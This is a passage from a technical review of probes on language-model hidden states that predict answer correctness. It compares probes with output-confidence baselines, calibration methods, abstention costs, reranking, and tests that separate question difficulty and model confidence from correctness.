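Suppose output confidence has an AUROC of 0.80 and a probe has 0.82, and both scores are normally distributed among right answers and among wrong ones. If the two scores are unrelated within each group, the best combination of them has an AUROC of 0.89. If their correlation within each group is 0.9, the best combination has an AUROC of only 0.82. The probe therefore improves on output confidence by 0.09 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, even though its own AUROC is the same in both.

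A researcher can measure the gain with a method called stacking:

1. Fit one logistic regression to each group of signals, and another to the hidden states.
2. Use cross-validation within the training data to give every training answer a score from classifiers that did not see it.
3. Fit a small logistic regression that combines the scores from the cheap signals, and a second that combines the same scores plus the hidden-state score.
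4. Compare the AUROCs of the two combinations on the same held-out questions.

Without the second step, the combined model would give far too much weight to the hidden-state score, because a probe can fit its own training labels almost perfectly.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their baseline combined five groups of signals: the answer itself, surface features such as length, the answer's text, the prompt, and a group containing token probabilities and agreement between samples. One task had about 1,750 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. In the other, the models had to recall the catalogue number of a hacking technique or software weakness from its description.

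| Task and model | Cheap signals combined | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The hidden state alone did best in the recall task, but there it added almost nothing to the baseline. That task is a poor test of correctness probes. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained a number missing from the catalogue, so a real number for the wrong technique counted as correct. The same numbers could also appear in the training and test data. For Qwen, the numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, so the baseline had very little room to improve.

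The multiple-choice results are more informative. Llama's gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when Li and colleagues added the full text of its response to the baseline, because Llama often explained its choice. When they removed token probabilities and agreement between samples, the gain from hidden states grew, but the combined detector got worse. A large gain can therefore just mean that the baseline was weak.

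In the same table, the hidden state alone beat all the low-compute signals combined on multiple choice. Adding those signals to it raised the AUROC by only 0.014 to 0.020, so someone who already has a probe may not need to compute them.

Other studies also find a large overlap between probes and simpler signals. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) reports that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved accuracy by at most about three percentage points over prompt features.

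### Do hidden states hold more than the output?

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correctness Is a Direction* that hidden states hold much more information about correctness than the model uses in its output. How strongly their results support this depends on the baseline.

They used a version of the difference of means, computed from only 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong options from the hidden state of the right one, then averaged the 50 differences into a direction. On 1,999 question-option pairs from ARC, the direction had an AUROC of 0.693 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.578 for log-probability.

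Exam writers supplied the options, so this does not test whether the model's own answer was right. The paper also states that the right option outscored all three wrong ones on 69.3% of questions, which conflicts with the 61.1% accuracy it gives for the same model and dataset. The 69.3% figure looks like the AUROC repeated by mistake.

The more serious problem was the baseline. Armstrong and colleagues used cloze scoring, which computes the log-probability of each option's text after the question, without listing the other options in the prompt. This makes models look weak. Qwen-2.5-7B got only 48% of the ARC questions right this way, compared with 80% for the direction. The usual way to test an instruction-tuned model is to list the options with letters and compare the probabilities of the letters. The 32-point gap therefore doesn't show that the direction would beat the model's own choice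 when the prompt lists every option.

The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, where a direction fitted to TruthfulQA questions was 72% to 81% accurate, compared with 29% to 40% for cloze scoring. This comparison used the same baseline, so the same doubt applies.

*Inside-Out* compares a probe against more output signals, on questions without answer options. It in effect computes a separate AUROC for each question, using the right and wrong answers to that question alone, so a probe that detects only a question's difficulty can't score well.

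The study used about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Three models each generated 1,000 answers per question, and another model graded them. A linear probe on the hidden states beat three output scores: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The probe's relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

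For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it to the list of answers.

The baselines in *Inside-Out* are limited too, because they score each answer separately and the model never compares the candidates directly. The study defines hidden knowledge as an advantage over every possible function of the output, which comparing the probe with three scores cannot establish. The probe was also trained on labelled questions of the same four types, while the scores were not trained at all. Stacking the three scores would give a fairer baseline and might shrink the gap. The evidence so far supports only the narrower claim that probes can rank a model's candidate answers better than the standard output scores do.

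### Turning scores into probabilities

Comparing the calibration of different signals is harder than comparing their rankings. An answer's log-probability does not estimate the probability that the answer is correct, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is meaningless until it is converted into such an estimate. Platt scaling and isotonic regression are the two common methods for this. Both use labelled answers that the probe did not see in training, because probes tend to be overconfident on their training data.

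Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the score z as its only input:

new probability = sigmoid(a·z + c)

For a probe, z is the total before the sigmoid. If the probe gives an answer a probability of 0.9, then z = 2.2. With a = 0.5 and c = −0.3, the new total is 0.5 × 2.2 − 0.3 = 0.8, and the new probability is 0.69. A value of a between 0 and 1 makes the predictions less extreme, and c moves them all up or down. If a is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change.

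Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises, whereas Platt scaling assumes an S-shaped curve. It sorts the answers by score and averages neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. Suppose five answers, from the lowest score to the highest, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Five answers are too few to justify probabilities of 0 and 1, which shows the method's weakness on small samples. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it is safer with a few hundred labels, while isotonic regression is a reasonable choice with a thousand or more.

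*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) shows why a probe's ranking and calibration need separate checks. The researchers trained probes on an eight-billion-parameter model that answers questions about future events and states how likely its answer is to be right. The probes combined the hidden states of many tokens in different ways. Attention probes learn which tokens to weight more, and covariance probes measure how features of the hidden states vary together across the text. The two kinds ranked answers about equally well, but the attention probes were persistently overconfident and the covariance probes were much better calibrated.

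On 3,020 answers to 302 questions, the chosen covariance probe separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as the model's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758). The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 against 0.093 for stated confidence. The model was overconfident, since answers it called 93% likely were right 70% of the time and those it called 75% likely were right 44% of the time. Probes at the end of the prompt, before the model made its forecast, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76, so most of the probe's signal concerned the question rather than the forecast.

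Sarfati and colleagues didn't recalibrate stated confidence in this comparison, although anyone with enough labels to train a probe has enough to fit Platt scaling. The probe's better ECE is therefore not a strong argument for using it. In a separate test on competition mathematics, they applied isotonic regression to the stated confidence of a model trained to report it well. The recalibrated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for the best output signal, and recalibration can't correct a bad ranking.

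### Deciding when to withhold an answer

Calibrated probabilities let a system weigh the cost of a mistake against the cost of giving no answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 4, withholding an answer costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being right, showing it costs 4(1 − p) on average. This is less than 1 only when p is above 0.75, so the system should show answers above that threshold and withhold the rest. In general, the threshold is

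1 − (cost of withholding / cost of a wrong answer)

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 answers are right, the system withholds the 500 with the lowest scores, and 400 of the remaining 500 are right.

| Policy | Withheld | Wrong answers shown | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 0 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Withhold the lowest-scored half | 500 | 100 | 900 |
| Withhold everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
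| Withhold exactly the wrong answers | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The probe cuts the cost from 1,600 to 900, but withholding every answer would already cut it to 1,000, so the probe's scores save only another 100. A cheaper signal, such as first-token confidence, might capture some of that saving. If the half of the answers it ranked highest contained 380 right answers and 120 wrong ones, its cost would be 980. The probe would then save 80 more per 1,000 answers than first-token confidence, and this is the saving to weigh against the cost of building and running it.

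Overconfidence can make the rule show answers that it should withhold. In the forecasting study, answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 are far above the threshold of 0.75, but only 70% of them were right. Showing them would incur an average penalty of 1.2 per answer, which is more than the penalty for withholding them. Underconfidence is also a problem, because a probe that ranks answers perfectly but never gives a probability above 0.75 would withhold every answer.

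### Choosing among several answers

A probe can also help a system choose among several answers to the same question. Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, built a verifier called LiLaVe to do this. It scores the hidden states of a solution's last 16 tokens at five layers, 80 states in all, and averages the scores. The classifier is XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. For each dataset, they trained it on 5,000 solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems.

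The table compares the probe's AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B with those of two low-compute signals and two much larger verifiers. Each verifier is a language model with eight billion parameters, trained on more than 250,000 examples.

| Dataset | LiLaVe | Log-probability | Stated confidence | Large verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.81 and 0.88 |
| GSM-Symbolic (reworked GSM8K) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 and 0.90 |
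| GSM-Symbolic, harder version | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.73 and 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 and 0.90 |
| MATH | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.79 and 0.90 |

LiLaVe beat the better of the two baselines by 0.06 to 0.15 on every dataset. Piotrowski and colleagues gave the log-probability baseline an advantage by choosing, for each test set, the number of final tokens that produced its best result. The table does not include agreement between samples, which is the natural comparison because a system that already generates several answers can count matches with almost no extra computation.

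Their reranking experiment compared three ways to choose an answer from up to 16 solutions the model wrote for each problem: the solution with the highest LiLaVe score, the most common final answer, or the most common answer after weighting each solution's vote by its LiLaVe score. Weighted voting was the most accurate on all four datasets. The margin was largest on MATH, but on both versions of GSM-Symbolic it was small and shrank as the number of solutions grew.

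Choosing the solution with the highest score did worse than weighted voting, and with many solutions it did worse than even plain voting. More solutions mean more chances for a wrong one to get an unusually high score. If 3% of wrong solutions score that high, the chance that at least one does is 11% among four wrong solutions and 39% among 16.

LiLaVe's scores also helped decide when to use more computation. Voting only on problems where the first solution had a low score was more accurate than plain voting with the same limited number of solutions. Asking the model to correct all its solutions lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 points, because the model changed many right answers. Asking for corrections only when the score was low raised accuracy on all four datasets, though the best threshold ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 and would need tuning for each use.

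Reranking can fail when the probe's training data don't resemble the answers it has to score. Armstrong and colleagues used the direction they had learned from ARC to choose among a model's five answers to each TriviaQA question. This gave an accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Perfect selection would have reached 46.7%. *Inside-Out* improved accuracy by a relative 12% with a probe trained on the same kind of question it was tested on, but needed 1,000 samples per question.

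LiLaVe scored 1,319 solutions in about 3.4 seconds on a laptop, while a large verifier took nearly 20 minutes on a graphics processor. The 3.4 seconds don't include the time needed to generate the solutions and store the hidden states. Piotrowski and colleagues put the speed-up at no more than a factor of two when generation is included.

Their results also leave open whether the decision trees were necessary. XGBoost beat logistic regression on GSM8K, but the settings they list for the regression don't include a tuned penalty. Tuning the penalty made a clear difference in Lee and colleagues' study, so it might have narrowed the gap here.

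## Testing whether the probe reads the question or the answer

A probe can outperform output confidence without detecting anything about the answer. Models make more mistakes on hard questions and unfamiliar topics, so a classifier that only detects such questions can predict correctness fairly well. That may be enough for sending hard questions to a stronger model, but it can't help a user choose between two conflicting answers to the same question.

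Hidden states contain information about difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that a linear probe's predictions correlated at 0.88 with human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics problems. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for probes predicting difficulty for humans, but 0.40 to 0.64 for probes predicting the model's own success rate from the same pre-generation states. Noise in the measured success rates may explain part of that gap.

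### How a difficulty detector gets a high AUROC

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, illustrate the problem with two questions and ten answers to each. The model answers the easy question correctly nine times and the hard one once. A classifier that recognises only the question gives all ten answers to the easy question a score of 1, and all ten answers to the hard one a score of 0. There are ten right and ten wrong answers, which make 100 pairs:

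| Right answer to | Wrong answer to | Pairs | Ranked correctly (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | 81 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC is 90/100 = 0.9. Within each question, though, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

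pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18 and the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.9. If a dataset has one answer per question, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC contains no comparison between answers to the same question. If it has a few answers to each of many questions, λ is still close to zero. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), which predicts whether AI agents will fail at a task, more than 99.93% of the pairs compared runs from different combinations of model and task. A score based only on task difficulty had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5.

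A problem's difficulty alone can predict whether an answer is correct as well as published probes do. Bulut took 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each one by the share of the other solutions to the same problem that were correct. Most problems had only one other solution. This score uses neither the text of the problem nor the solution being scored, yet it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873.

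A probe applied before the model generates an answer gives every answer to the same question the same score, so its within-question AUROC is always 0.5. A researcher can still test whether that score predicts this model's success better than a predictor based on the question's text or another model's hidden states.

### What each test can rule out

| Test | Explanation it can rule out | Explanations it leaves open |
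|---|---|---|
| Remove prompt length from the hidden state | The probe detects only length | Every other sign of difficulty |
| Compare with a classifier on the question's text | The probe detects only what that classifier can find | Difficulty that a better reader of the text could find |
| Compare with a probe on another model's hidden states | The probe detects only difficulty that both models' states reflect | Differences in how well the two models represent the question |
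| Swap the answers in the training data | Patterns in the questions account for the whole score | Artefacts in the wording of the answers |
| Compare right and wrong answers to one question | The probe detects only the question | Answer length, wording and the model's confidence |

Di Cicco's control for prompt length in the code study is an example of the first test. This test is the weakest because a short problem can still be hard, and a classifier could recognise that difficulty from the problem's subject.

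The within-question test is the strongest, but it requires several answers per question and can use only questions with both right and wrong answers. If a model gets a question right 95% of the time, four sampled answers will include both right and wrong ones only about 19% of the time. The test also leaves out every question the model always gets wrong, so it can't show whether a probe detects consistent errors.

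### Baselines that use only the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well a question's text predicts whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer correctly. They converted each question into a vector with sBERT, a sentence-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on the vectors. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six sets of factual questions (*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*).

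The probe can use three shortcuts to predict correctness from the question alone. Some topics are easier for the model than others. Some question types, such as those with two options, are easier to guess. Some datasets list only one of several right answers, so the grader marks valid answers wrong more often on certain topics.

Topic mattered most on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions. LLaMA got nearly all questions right in some topics and nearly all wrong in others. The table compares the text classifier with a small neural network trained on LLaMA's hidden states, before and after Seo and colleagues split the data so that no topic appeared in both training and testing.

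| ParaRel split | Question text | Hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Separate topics | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

The probe on LLaMA's hidden states scores 0.89, but sBERT scores 0.83 from the text alone. Seo and colleagues attribute the difference to LLaMA's awareness of its own knowledge. This probably overstates LLaMA's self-knowledge, because a model as small as sBERT may not recognise that a person or place is obscure. A larger model could learn this from the same text without access to LLaMA.

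*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* builds the comparison into its scoring. Its author, Vladimir Kazei, wrote a benchmark called ConfabQA with 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. The questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the model's training data ends. Obscure facts are included because, without them, predicting that the model will get a question wrong would be almost the same as detecting that the question mentions a recent year.

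A probe on ConfabQA gets credit only for the accuracy it gains over the best of four baselines. The first uses the words of the question, and the second uses numerical features such as length and the year mentioned. The third adds the subject area to those features, and the fourth also adds the question category, which is a rough measure of difficulty.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the best probe at the end of the prompt beat the baseline by 2.4 percentage points on all questions and by 3.0 on questions about facts from before the cut-off, but was 2.5 points worse on the obscure facts alone. The results varied by 3 to 6 points between parts of the data, so none of these differences is clearly real.

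The probe added much more for Llama 3.2 3B on two other datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. In samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it added 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Model size doesn't explain the gap, since the probe for the larger Qwen3-4B added only 5.8 points on PopQA. Refusals don't explain most of it either. Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, but its probe still added 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA after Kazei excluded refusals.

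Kazei suggests that the cause is a stage of Llama 3's training that taught it to refuse questions it tends to get wrong. The experiment can't confirm this, because Llama and Qwen differ in many other ways. The baselines may also be too weak on PopQA, where the subjects range from famous to obscure. Word counts don't indicate whether an unfamiliar name is famous, but a language model's hidden states might. Qwen's small gain suggests that weak baselines aren't the whole explanation, but a probe on another model's hidden states would be a better check.

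The data and the scoring also have problems. Kazei did not verify the reference answers for the 400 questions about recent events, and an automated check flagged 22 of the questions as having a wrong answer or a false premise. The probe's score is the best of 29 layers, chosen on the evaluation data, while the baseline's is the best of only four, which slightly favours the probe.

### The 2024 study by Kapoor and colleagues

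Kapoor and colleagues ran several of these tests together in 2024. They used LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, which are now several generations old, and compared three ways of predicting whether an answer was right:

- a small neural network on the final-layer embedding of the unchanged model, after it had read the question and the proposed answer
- the same network, with a small set of added weights that let the model's hidden states adapt to the task
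- a model with such added weights, trained to reply whether the answer was correct.

All three were trained on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets and tested on MMLU, both in its multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options. The added weights mattered mainly on the open-ended questions.

Kapoor and colleagues tested how much a predictor could learn from the questions alone by replacing the model's answers in the training data with wrong options while keeping the original correctness labels. A question the model had answered correctly was still labelled 1, even though the answer shown was now wrong. The predictor could therefore learn only which questions the model tended to get right. They compare this to guessing how often a friend makes mistakes in a foreign language by recognising which language it is, without understanding it.

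The third method did much worse when trained on these swapped answers than on the real ones, and about as well as the classifier on the unchanged model. The full fine-tuned version was therefore using the link between question and answer. The classifier on the unchanged model did no better than a predictor that had learned only from questions. This doesn't prove that it ignored the answers, because two classifiers can have the same score for different reasons, and the swap was applied only to the fine-tuned version.

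Two other comparisons supported the same conclusion. On open-ended MMLU, classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings from sBERT and OpenAI performed as well as the one trained on the unchanged model's hidden states. And a fine-tuned Mistral 7B predicted the errors of LLaMA-2 7B better than LLaMA-2 7B predicted its own. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the signal was probably not specific to the model that wrote the answer. But Mistral was the stronger model, so it may have predicted LLaMA's errors better simply because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

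The classifier on the unchanged model also transferred poorly from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The third method transferred well, and even beat a classifier trained on open-ended questions with the unchanged model.

These results are a reason to be cautious about one kind of probe, but they don't settle whether hidden states contain information about the answer. Kapoor and colleagues tried only the last layer, which is often not the best, and a classifier using the hidden states at the exact answer tokens might have done better.

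### Does a model's own state predict its errors best?

If a probe detects only general difficulty, a probe on another model's hidden states should predict correctness just as well. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using fine-tuned models instead of probes. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU.

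When the predictor could read the answer, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, the same confound as in the Mistral comparison. They hid the answer to remove this confound. Llama then predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen did about as well, with 78.2%.

That near-tie is weak evidence because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would have been about as accurate as either model. Another result from the study is more convincing. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, and it predicted Llama-3.1-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 after training on Llama's answers alone. Many of the errors must follow shared patterns, because other models' mistakes helped predict Llama's.

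In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions to predict whether a target model's answer would be correct, using hidden states from the end of the question. For each target, one probe used the target's own hidden states, and each of the others used those of a different model reading the same question. They tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters and later a fourth with 32 billion.

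On the full test sets, the model's own states had little or no advantage over other models' states. But the models were right or wrong together on about 75% to 80% of questions, so a signal that predicts one model's success usually predicts another's too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table shows the AUROC of the own-model probe minus that of the best other-model probe, averaged over layers.

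| Model predicted | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

The four advantages on TriviaQA disagreements were statistically significant, and results were similar on HotpotQA, another factual dataset. The advantage was close to zero in early layers and grew in later ones. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that hidden states contain model-specific information about factual recall, whereas success in mathematics depends mostly on the problem.

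The effect is small, though. The published percentages imply that the own-model probes had AUROCs of only about 0.49 to 0.57 on the TriviaQA disagreements. The test also disadvantages the other model's probe. If that model's hidden states reflect its own success, they mislead the probe on these questions, because that model succeeds whenever the target fails. The gap between the probes is evidence that hidden states contain model-specific information, but it overstates the benefit of using the target's own states. On ordinary questions, that benefit was at most about 0.02 in this comparison.

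A probe that works on a different model's hidden states would help companies that can't access those of the model they use. Singh (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, had smaller open models read other models' answers and trained a detector on the readers' activations. AUROC varied by only 0.023 across seven readers, although the largest was 18 times the size of the smallest. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also detects errors from a reader's hidden states, but doesn't compare them with the states of the model that wrote the answer. Both studies use RAGTruth, which labels whether a document supports the answer, so they don't show how well a reader's states predict errors in answers that a model gives from memory.

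### Comparing two answers to the same question

The remaining test holds the question fixed. To train a probe for it, a researcher can take the hidden states of all the answers to a question and subtract their average from each one, which removes whatever the answers have in common. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does this for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order.

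Bulut applied the within-question test to a probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of reasoning, as in earlier published work. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B generated 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 in the earlier work. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. The within-problem AUROC was indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions tested, up to 512 tokens.

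The pooled AUROC also fell quickly, to 0.586 after 16 tokens. Bulut attributes the drop to the probe detecting traces of the prompt, which fade as the model writes.

A probe trained on states with each problem's average subtracted did slightly better, reaching 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely got wrong. In two of these, the failed solutions were a quarter to a sixth as long as the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning first. The main limitation is that Bulut recomputed the hidden states with a compressed version of the model, which could have removed weak signals.

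Kirin found a stronger within-question signal in Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Each synthetic logic puzzle gave the model some facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers per puzzle and averaged the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin excluded answers that stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens.

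On the first set of 599 puzzles, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. Only 45 of the 412 held-out answers were wrong, and the 95% interval for the difference in AUROC was 0.129 to 0.365.

Token confidence is a weak baseline here because it doesn't include the puzzle's difficulty. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 more puzzles and added six facts about each one to the baseline, such as the number of rules and proof steps. One of the six was the correct option, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

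| Predictor, second set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of them | 0.734 |

The hidden states alone did no better than the baseline. Combining the two added 0.053, but the interval (−0.006 to 0.109) includes zero. Most of the hidden states' apparent advantage over token confidence could therefore come from the difficulty of the questions.

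The within-question test gave a clearer result. The second set's held-out data had 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, drawn from 43 puzzles. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%, compared with 52% for the baseline. Puzzle difficulty can't explain this, because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

The probe may still not have been detecting errors in the reasoning. In 78% of the 237 such pairs in the second set, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the right one. Kirin scored each pair with a probe that had not been trained on that pair's puzzle. The probe ranked 76% of the pairs correctly when the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner, and 52% of the others. It seems to have detected signs that the model was about to answer too quickly. These signs were also in the visible text, since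 a simple word-based classifier reading the same tokens ranked 75% of the 73 held-out pairs correctly.

The result may not extend beyond these puzzles and this model. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K, and 57% of 102 pairs correctly on a related version of Ouro. Both intervals include 50%, the rate expected by chance. The GSM8K result agrees with Bulut's finding that early hidden states are little help in predicting which attempt at a mathematics problem will succeed.

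Probes that read the hidden states after the answer have done better at distinguishing between answers to the same question, as in *Inside-Out* and in Orgad and colleagues' experiment, where a probe chose among 30 answers.

Kirin also tested whether a different probe, which used all the text up to the line stating the final answer, could help decide which answers to withhold. With 30% of answers withheld, 92.6% of those shown were right when the probe was used, compared with 88.4% using only length, token confidence and whether the answer had reached the token limit. The 4.2-point gain is about 18 more correct answers among the roughly 430 shown. The reasoning had often given the conclusion before the final line, so the gain isn't evidence that the first 48 tokens help with this decision. When the system could wait for all four answers and count how many agreed, the 48-token probe gave no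 measurable improvement.

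## Telling confidence apart from correctness

Comparing answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as the explanation for a probe's accuracy, but the probe could still be detecting how confident the model is in each answer. A confident model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and repeats it when asked again. Models are right more often when they are confident, so a probe trained on correctness labels can score well by learning confidence.

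Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and a probe detects only whether the model is confident in each answer. The probe assigns confident answers a 0.9 probability of being correct and the others 0.4. These probabilities match the actual share of correct answers in each group.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (probe gives 0.9) | 540 | **60, which the probe misses** |
| Unsure (probe gives 0.4) | 160 | 240 |

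This probe gives the 60 confident errors the same score as the 540 confident right answers. It still looks like a good correctness probe on both of the usual measures, with an AUROC of 0.79 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Users are also least likely to notice the confident errors, because those answers show no hesitation.

The 60 confident errors are 6% of the answers but account for about 30% of the cross-entropy loss, because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. If they differed from the confident right answers in some consistent, linear way, the regression could use that difference to reduce its loss. But with 2,560 dimensions, the regression can easily memorise 60 examples, and they may be too few to reveal a pattern that holds on new questions. There may also be no such pattern, because a model that learned a false fact from its training text may recall it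 in the same way as a true one.

A simple check is to compute the AUROC only on confident answers, such as those the model repeats in all ten of ten samples. The probe in the example would get 0.5. With 60 errors and 540 correct answers, a result of 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08, so this check needs a large test set. Orgad and colleagues' probes were also poor at recognising questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

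### Training a probe to predict uncertainty

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict uncertainty on purpose. Their labels record whether the model's answers to a question vary in meaning, so they need no reference answers. They computed the labels as follows:

1. Generate one answer by always choosing the most probable token, and store its hidden states.
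2. Sample ten more answers to the same question at a temperature of 1.
3. Group the samples by meaning. Two answers belong together if a second language model judges that each implies the other.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, using each group's share of the samples as its probability.
5. Label the entropy "high" or "low", using the cut-off that keeps the values within each group closest to their average.

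For example, if six of ten sampled answers are Canberra, three are Sydney and one is Melbourne, the entropy is 0.90. It would be 2.30 if all ten answers were different and 0 if they were all the same. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts from a single hidden state whether the entropy is labelled high or low, so once trained it needs no extra samples.

Across four question-answering datasets, these probes distinguished high from low entropy with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95 when they used hidden states from the end of the answer. The AUROCs were only slightly lower when they used hidden states from the end of the question. Some of the high scores are easy to reach because one dataset, BioASQ, contains many yes-no questions. These allow few different answers, so a probe can do well by recognising the question type.

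A second experiment is better evidence that the probe detects uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy fell too, although its training data contained no such passages.

To see how well uncertainty predicts errors, they compared these uncertainty probes with ordinary correctness probes on the same hidden states, across six combinations of model and answer length. On the datasets used for training, the two kinds did about equally well, with the uncertainty probe's average AUROC for detecting wrong answers ranging from 0.020 below the correctness probe's to 0.028 above it. On datasets not used for training, the uncertainty probe did better in all six combinations, by 0.022 to 0.105. Computing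 the entropy from ten fresh samples still worked better than either probe.

The transfer result fits the idea that correctness probes learn both the model's uncertainty and patterns specific to the training data, and that mainly the uncertainty is useful on other datasets. But the result could have other causes. Both kinds of probe used scikit-learn's default penalty, which can be much too weak for hidden states, and a weak penalty could do more harm when the labels are noisier. For short answers, the correctness labels came from word overlap with the reference answer, which adds noise that the entropy labels don't have. The paper also describes the transfer test inconsistently, in one passage as training on one dataset and testing on the others, and in another as training on all but one and testing on the one left out.

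Uncertainty probes can still miss confident errors, even though they transfer better. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Sydney" every time, its answers have zero entropy, just as they would if it answered "Canberra" every time. Because the training labels are based on entropy, the probe is trained to treat the two cases alike.

### When the target is accuracy itself

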